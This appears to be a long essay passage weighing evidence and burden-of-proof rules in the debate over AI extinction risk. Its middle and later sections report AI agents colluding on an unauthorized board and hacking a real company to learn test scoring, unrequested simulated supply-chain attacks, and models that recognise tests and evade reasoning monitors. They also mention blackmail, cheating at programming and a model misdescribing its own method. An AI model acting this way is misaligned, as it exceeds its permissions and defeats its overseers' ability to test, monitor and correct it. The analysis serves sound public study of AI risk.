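A commenter on the essay, who studies the safety of superintelligence but doubts that language models will lead to it, accepted the analogy and changed its details. He said a lecture on fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and some of the field's founders feared that it would wipe us out. He also argued that human brains run on algorithms, which engineers could run on faster chips once somebody discovers them. Another commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, mind reading should be possible because the brain is physical, yet we seem to be nowhere near it.

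### Evolution and copying

Evolution produced brains, so a process with no understanding can produce intelligence. This doesn't show that engineers, who can aim for intelligence deliberately, should manage it too. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may be very weak evidence about how hard it was to evolve. Whether intelligent life evolves on nine out of ten suitable planets or only one in a billion, everyone who asks how hard it was lives on a planet where it did evolve.

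The strength of the argument from evolution depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Some philosophers think that your own existence is a reason to favour theories on which there are more observers. On their view, you should think that intelligence evolves easily, and the argument keeps most of its force. Other philosophers reject that rule.

Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that is less biased by the fact that we exist. Octopuses solve puzzles and crows make tools, though their ancestors separated from ours long before any of these lines had large brains. We could have existed even if these animals were stupid, so their intelligence is better evidence than ours that such abilities evolve fairly often. It is weaker evidence about language and science, since only our own line developed them.

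Repeating what evolution did would also take far more computing power than is available. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and today's fastest supercomputers manage about 10¹⁸. Training is a shortcut because the program calculates which small change to each of a network's internal numbers would reduce its errors, instead of relying on helpful mutations to arise by chance. Developers don't need to understand the resulting network, just as nobody had to understand the octopus for it to evolve.

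Another way to do without a theory of intelligence would be to copy a brain. In 2024 a large team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and his colleagues used the wiring to build a simple computer simulation and predict which neurons the fly needs in order to start feeding, and experiments confirmed most of their predictions. But biologists have had the wiring of a roundworm with only 302 neurons since 1986, and still no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the worm's body change it. Even without a theory of intelligence, people copying a brain would need to know enough about neurons to decide which details to copy. They would also have to scale up from the fly's brain to a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons.

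### The record of AI forecasts

Landau-Taylor could point to many failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. It took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later denied having said it.

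Simon and Newell had a theory of intelligence. They thought that solving a problem meant searching through possible steps using rules of thumb, and they had written programs that did so. The theory made them confident in their predictions, but the predictions were inaccurate.

Predictions that machines would not do something have also been wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might get bored with chess, but Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, 19 years later.

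In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at about 9 per cent. The superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at about 2 per cent. Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

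These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year with confidence. But Landau-Taylor treats uncertainty as a reason to expect a late date, which is the mistake Sotala pointed out to Brooks. He denies that there is any firm basis for prediction, yet says in the same sentence that enhancing human intelligence seems more likely to take a century or several. His criticism of plans that only make sense if AGI comes at a particular time, such as delaying it a few years in the hope of a better government, is stronger.

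His criticism weakens the extinction argument itself less, since that argument doesn't specify a date. Landau-Taylor notes that its leading proponents, including Yudkowsky, are not strongly committed to an early date, and that Yudkowsky has spoken against "AI timelines". The proponents still have to show that superintelligence is likely at some point.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known attempt to replace guesses about AI progress with a trend. METR found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model can do it. In early 2025, models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes and rarely succeeded at tasks that took more than four hours. METR can use this relationship to make predictions without knowing why it holds.

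The method is as follows. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so the horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. It isn't how long the model can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

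The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 she predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it a 20 per cent chance of passing 40 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra works at METR, so even people close to the data can be surprised by it.

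METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. A working week is about 40 hours, the upper end of Cotra's January forecast, though METR has changed its set of tasks since then.

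The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the point where it succeeds half the time, and by the spring it was running out of them. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The new set has longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human completion times as estimates.

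The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the rate of growth. An error that grew with the length of the task could make the doubling time wrong, for example if METR had recruited better professionals for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more of METR's data.

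### What the trend leaves out

Anyone can extend the trend line to estimate when the horizon will reach a working year. That is about 50 working weeks, or between five and six doublings from today's horizon. It would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than three years if it doubles every seven. But the data don't guarantee that the trend will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, attributes the recent speed partly to a kind of training that still takes up a small share of developers' computing budgets, and predicts that the horizon will grow more slowly once that share becomes large.

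A long horizon on METR's tasks may also not carry over to other tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the trend with figures from inside two AI companies for the length of real research task at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. That length was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from how tasks are timed, since METR times people who are new to a problem, and a specialist who already knows it may be up to ten times faster.

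If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only cause a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. Success varied widely by task, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Newport had written a year earlier that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, which no longer describes them well.

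METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, though the November update included some that don't. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Planning a campaign against human opposition seems to require a lot of judgement, so these results are relevant to the premise that a hostile AI would win.

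Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences between the original tasks and real work, most of which METR had acknowledged. None of the tasks involved other agents, few required the model to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few had severe consequences for mistakes. An AI trying to take control of a country would face all three difficulties at once.

Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low standard. If b is 1 in the curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time at 4-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only at tasks of about 10 minutes. METR has too few very short tasks to measure 99 per cent reliability directly, so the 10-minute figure is an extrapolation.

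Reliability matters less when one success is enough. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. The same applies to a burglar who can try every door in the street, but one who sets off an alarm at the first door may not reach the second. Reliability matters even more in a long plan where every step has to work. If each of ten steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 11 per cent of the time.

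### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important thing to forecast may be whether AI will accelerate its own development. METR has made a first attempt to measure this, using Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

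Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away.

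There are reasons to be more cautious. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, citing commercial secrets, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain much of it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

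A single measurement also can't show whether an intelligence explosion is coming. For that, someone would have to repeat it with better models.

### Forecasting what a system will do

You can predict that Stockfish will beat you at chess without predicting its moves. That prediction is safe because Stockfish has played so many games against people. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so forecasts of its behaviour have to be based on weaker systems that may differ in kind. In 2026 there was more evidence for such forecasts than before.

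In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

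Newport blames OpenAI. He says the company took a common technology that millions of programmers use without much trouble, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a large number of agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

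This may be the right explanation of the incident, but proponents can accept it. They have long expected that a system trained to get a high score would do things nobody asked for in order to get it, and that some developers would be careless. The attack is evidence for both, but much weaker evidence that a machine would turn against humanity. The agents were in a hacking test, so attacking computers wasn't unusual, and there is no sign that they were trying to hurt anyone. OpenAI's staff also contained them after the attack.

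The UK AI Security Institute tested for similar conduct in a simulation. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

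These percentages are modest forecasts. Someone who ran Astra a hundred more times under the same conditions should expect about 29 attacks. The tests don't directly show how the public version, which has the safeguards, would behave, or how likely extinction is, since that would need many further steps to succeed against real opposition. But they show that a more capable system can be more prone to unauthorized action than a less capable one, at least under these conditions. The testers learned this by watching the systems, without needing a theory of human intelligence.

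Tests like these help predict what a system will do only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it is in a test. In some tests it is also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A driving examiner has the same problem with a candidate who slows down only for the exam, but the examiner knows that the candidate is human and roughly what the candidate wants.

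### Machines that nobody fully understands

The difficulty would be smaller if developers could look inside a model and see why it acts as it does, but they can do this only partly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Someone who relied on that account, or who assumed that the model added as people do, would have been wrong about its method.

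Knowing a mechanism like this matters most when conditions change. Someone who has only a record of right answers can predict more right answers to similar sums, but needs to know the method to predict where it will fail. A superintelligence would be a very large change. Proponents of the case for AI risk who are sure it would seek power, and critics who are sure it would stay as manageable as today's chatbots, are both extrapolating from systems whose workings they mostly can't see. A complete account of the human brain might not help either group much, since the machine could reach its answers differently.

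## Who has to show what, and to what standard

When both sides extrapolate from systems they mostly can't see into, each can ask the other for evidence first. Reason's reviewer wants extraordinary evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares, and Stephen wants a science of human intelligence from their critics. Demands like these usually rely on one of three rules about the burden of proof. The rules lead to different answers about AI because each has a different default, which is what we should believe or do if neither side proves its case.

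### Three rules

One rule is that whoever asserts something must prove it. In a criminal court, a defendant goes free if the prosecutor fails to prove guilt, even if the jurors suspect he did it. For AI, the rule requires proponents to support the claim that a superintelligence would probably kill us, and critics who say it wouldn't to support theirs. Someone who asserts neither has nothing to prove. If neither side proves its claim, the default is to withhold belief. But the rule doesn't provide a default action for AI, as courts do by releasing the defendant, so we would still have to decide whether companies may keep building AI.

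Another rule, which Carl Sagan made famous, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It assumes that such claims start with a low probability. To raise a claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 50 per cent, the evidence has to be 999 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim starts at 20 per cent, the evidence only has to be four times as probable. The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but people disagree about what probability the extinction claim should start with.

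Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) shows how easily either side can choose a base rate that suits it. A critic can say that people have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none killed everyone, so the base rate is about zero. A proponent can say that a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in our ancestry and wiped it out each time, so the base rate is about 100 per cent. (The fossils don't show that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors, but Alexander is only illustrating the problem.) People on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis". Choosing the better comparison means arguing about how AI resembles an invention or a species, which is no easier than the original question.

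Under the third rule, whoever imposes a risk on others must show that it is acceptably small. By default, drug companies can't sell a medicine until they have tested it. Chemical regulation shows how much the default matters. The European Union's 2006 regulation follows the principle of "no data, no market". In the United States, until Congress changed the law in 2016, most chemicals already in use stayed on sale unless the Environmental Protection Agency could show that they posed an unreasonable risk. In 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban because the agency hadn't met that standard.

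This rule puts the burden on AI companies, since they would be exposing everyone to the danger. But people who oppose restrictions can apply much the same rule to governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state needs a justification the public can accept before it limits anyone's freedom, so the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" and falls on people who call for restrictions. Their default is the freedom to build, while people who want restrictions start from a world without superintelligence.

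None of the three rules requires anyone to explain human intelligence. But the lack of an explanation can still be evidence about what engineers will be able to build, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### What the missing account is worth as evidence

Suppose again that a reader starts with a 20 per cent probability, this time for the claim that dangerous AI will exist by a certain date. Her evidence is still that no accepted account of human intelligence exists today. The effect on her estimate depends on how much engineers need such an account to build dangerous AI.

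If she thinks they hardly need it, she could put the probability of the evidence at 0.90 if the AI is coming and 0.95 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 0.19.

We can imagine 1,000 possible worlds. Dangerous AI arrives in 200 of them, and scientists today have no account of intelligence in 180 of those 200. It doesn't arrive in the other 800, and scientists have no account in 760 of those. We live in one of the 940 worlds without an account, and dangerous AI arrives in 180 of them, or about 19 per cent.

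If she thinks instead that an account is nearly essential, she might lower the 0.90 to 0.30. The calculation becomes

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 0.07.

So the same evidence lowers her estimate from 20 per cent to either 19 or 7, depending only on whether builders need the theory. If she can't decide and uses the midpoint value of 0.60, she gets about 14 per cent. The histories of the steam engine and the atomic bomb are relevant because they help her choose that value.

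A critic who wants to bring the probability below 1 per cent with this evidence alone would have to lower the 0.90 to less than 0.04. That would mean that if dangerous AI were coming by the date, scientists would almost certainly understand intelligence by now. This is more plausible for early dates than for late ones, so the missing account counts more against early dates. If the date is 2030, scientists and engineers have little time left to find an account and use it. If the date is 2100, they have more than seventy years, and we should expect scientists to lack an account today even if one turns out to be essential.

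All of these numbers are invented, and they concern the arrival of dangerous AI, which is only part of the extinction argument.

### Where the starting number comes from

A critic can also ask how the reader got her 20 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from Yann LeCun's zero to Yudkowsky's almost 100 per cent, with Geoffrey Hinton's at about 50 per cent.

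Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. An insurer can justify an estimate to a sceptic by counting the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will control it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

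Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a good record in other forecasts doesn't help much. One forecaster might know the true probability of every event and report it. A second might do the same but never give a probability below 1 per cent, so she would exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Few questions in an ordinary set concern such unlikely events, so her scores would hardly suffer. They calculate that under the logarithmic rule you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster to be confident which was better.

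titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that counting deaths from today's AI wouldn't solve the problem. The count would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, and people are worried about a later one.

All this is a good reason for a minister not to cite "10 per cent" as if somebody had measured it, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters exaggerate, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader commented below the essay that the same uncertainty applies to this claim, since Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader is right on this point,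 because the essay leaves the argument for the claim to a later one.

Defining a vague term precisely enough to score a forecast matters here, because the resulting definition may describe something nobody fears. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The combined forecast was 96 per cent. The question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast under that definition but thought the definition was too watered down to matter for policy.

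### Predictions that could fail

In Mechanize's November 2025 essay, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also predicts something about the AI we already have, so that people can test it. They say it would be unreasonable to ask the pair to produce a hostile superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that training gives AI systems alien drives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. To support it, they list six kinds of misbehaviour, including models that resorted to blackmail or cheated at programming and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Mechanize answers that all of this is human behaviour, since people cheat and blackmail each other and Hitler was a person. They add that most conversations with chatbots are harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendliness is weak evidence, since companies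 train models to seem friendly. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade biscuits plans to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

Mechanize is right that bad behaviour doesn't support a theory whose defenders would have explained good behaviour equally well. But if proponents and critics expect the same behaviour from weak systems, we can't tell from today's chatbots which of them is right about strong ones. Similarly, if two engineers disagree about whether a bridge can carry a hundred lorries but both expect it to carry ten, watching ten cross safely doesn't favour either. Mechanize's own forecast, that developers can keep making AI safe by fixing problems as they appear, is also untested for systems that could overpower us.

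They do have a record to extrapolate from, because OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But in 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks more often than an older model did, which makes that record less reassuring.

Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers will get only one try, because every safety measure has to work the first time it faces an AI able to kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also dispute this claim. They use Microsoft as a counterexample to such a sharp division between weak and strong. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it couldn't take over the world either. They argue that if AI systems spend years at a similar level of power, people will see problems and correct them. A proponent of the case for AI risk has to show that this period would be too short, or that AI systems would hide their faults during it. Newer models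 are better at recognising tests, which gives some support to the possibility that they would hide faults.

Critics often ask for a stated path to extinction too. A commenter on a study by the Forecasting Research Institute listed some things that have never happened and that such a path would probably need. Supply chains have never been so automated that they could run without people, for example, and technology has never been so connected that one hacker could take over all of it. This is a fair request for mechanisms. But it would be unfair to reject the risk because any one detailed story is unlikely. If there were ten independent routes to extinction and each had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be

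1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Independence matters because if all ten routes require a machine to keep power stations running without human help, and it can't, all ten fail. A proponent doesn't need to know which route an AI would take, but does need to identify the obstacles the routes share and explain how the AI would get past them.

### Uncertainty and delay

Alexander's essay was a reply to Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels at the outset, and that the same is true of AI. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many and thought we should "take the plunge". Alexander calls this reasoning the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

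Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, with killing us as only one of them. That wouldn't make the risk 1 per cent, because we have no reason to think the items are equally likely. He also recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, before anyone had studied whether the virus spread between people, experts said there was no evidence that it did, and some people took this to mean that it didn't.

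His argument is weaker when he says that we should assign 50 per cent to any statement we are totally uncertain about. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which contains two made-up words. This repeats the mistake of counting what the aliens might want, with two possibilities instead of a hundred. If we learned that bloxors come in three kinds, one of them greeblic, the same rule would give a third. His criticism of Cowen doesn't need the rule, only the point that ignorance gives no reason to choose a number near zero. His own estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction doesn't follow from ignorance either, so he would have to defend it with arguments about AI.

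Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply a similar idea to governments in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. If politicians wait for strong evidence before they regulate, they may never get it, because companies hold much of the information and have reasons not to publish it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A run of successes can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

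They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is of limited use. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the tobacco companies were resisting evidence that already existed. Their main examples also all involve dangers that proved real, and we would need to count false alarms too to judge how often we should act on an early warning.

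Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process regulation is more convincing. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce information. They propose fifteen process rules, such as registering powerful models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

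California has followed this distinction fairly closely. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. He asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

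The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about a hundred experts wrote, described the problem in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. The report doesn't recommend particular policies, but it describes ways to ease the dilemma, such as agreeing in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards, or requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

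### What the experts disagree about

If the dispute were mainly about the meaning of "intelligence", experts should agree more once they have a definition. Two studies gave experts something close to one.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, defining AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He asked whether they agreed with nine statements based on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews. None of them was about whether anyone can define intelligence. Even with a shared definition, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves.

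The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and others saw it as an agent that might escape control. Field concludes that the disagreement comes partly from different conceptions of what AI is. An agreed definition of intelligence wouldn't end this conceptual dispute, because the dispute is about whether machines will have goals.

He also suspects that some sceptics haven't come across the arguments. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources, and 63 per cent of his respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better tended to worry more, but the correlation was weak, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and he recruited most of the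 safety researchers through a fellowship he belonged to.

A smaller study suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024), 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 reading and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the institute's larger tournament, in which neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

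The smaller study is especially useful because the organisers also defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance of such AI existing by 2100 at 90 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. But their estimates of the chance that it would destroy us differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

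The institute found four main sources of this disagreement:

- how long it will take before AI is far more capable than humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Definitions could affect the first, since people have to decide which domains are relevant. The other three concern machines and institutions.

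The two groups also judged evidence differently. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. They started from the thought that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, while the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Although the participants were paid to take the question seriously, their disagreement was an example of what Alexander calls reference class tennis, in which each side compares AI to a different set of past cases.

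Both groups could name evidence that would change their minds, though. The sceptics would worry more if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and the concerned would worry less if testers hadn't found this by 2030. By the groups' own estimates, learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An explanation of human intelligence wasn't among the main evidence that either group said would change their minds.

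The samples were tiny, and the forecasts date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Some participants may have changed their minds since.

### How much proof each measure needs

Acting on a risk can take less evidence than believing in it, and how much a government needs depends on what it wants to do. Suppose a measure costs c, a catastrophe would cost L, and the measure would prevent a fraction r of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure is worth its cost when

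p × r × L > c, or p > c / (r × L).

Set L at 1,000 units and consider three measures with invented costs and effects:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Independent audits | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| A ban | 100 | 50% | 20% |

With these figures, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, at 0.38 per cent, should support monitoring but not audits. The median AI expert, at 3 per cent, should support both but oppose a ban. Alexander, at 33 per cent, should support all three. They could all agree to start monitoring now without settling anything else. Monitoring would also give them information to revise their estimates, a benefit the table leaves out.

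Some sceptics also see the practical overlap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report of the adversarial collaboration, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes one who thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance. In the example, that holds for monitoring but not for a ban.

The results are sensitive to L. If the loss from a catastrophe were ten times as large, a risk of 2 per cent would be enough to justify a ban. Some proponents include everyone who might ever live in the loss, which makes L so large that almost any risk would justify almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Anyone who relies on an enormous L has to defend it as carefully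 as p.

The other two quantities need defending too. A ban might drive research into secret laboratories or to countries that take less care. If it increased the danger, no estimate of p would justify it. A ban would also do harm by delaying or preventing some medical advances. A developer who says that audits are too expensive should likewise have to show how much they cost.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that policymakers don't have to ask experts for probabilities. One alternative, based on the calculation, is for a minister to work out the threshold for a measure first and then ask whether the risk is plausibly above it. That is easier to answer than "what is the risk?" if the threshold is very low or very high. She can't avoid the question entirely, because a government that does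 nothing is acting as if the risk were below every threshold.

### Banning something that doesn't exist

Governments have banned things before they existed. In 2001 the United Kingdom made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, although nobody had cloned a human being. Parliament didn't have to decide what makes someone a clone, because it could prohibit a procedure. This example counts against the objection, made by some critics, that a government can't ban superintelligence because nobody has built one or can say exactly what it would be.

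Superintelligence is harder to regulate because nobody knows the procedure for building it. Lawmakers have to base rules on something they can already observe, such as what a system can do, how much computing power its developers used to train it, or what harm it might cause. Current laws on advanced AI use all three.

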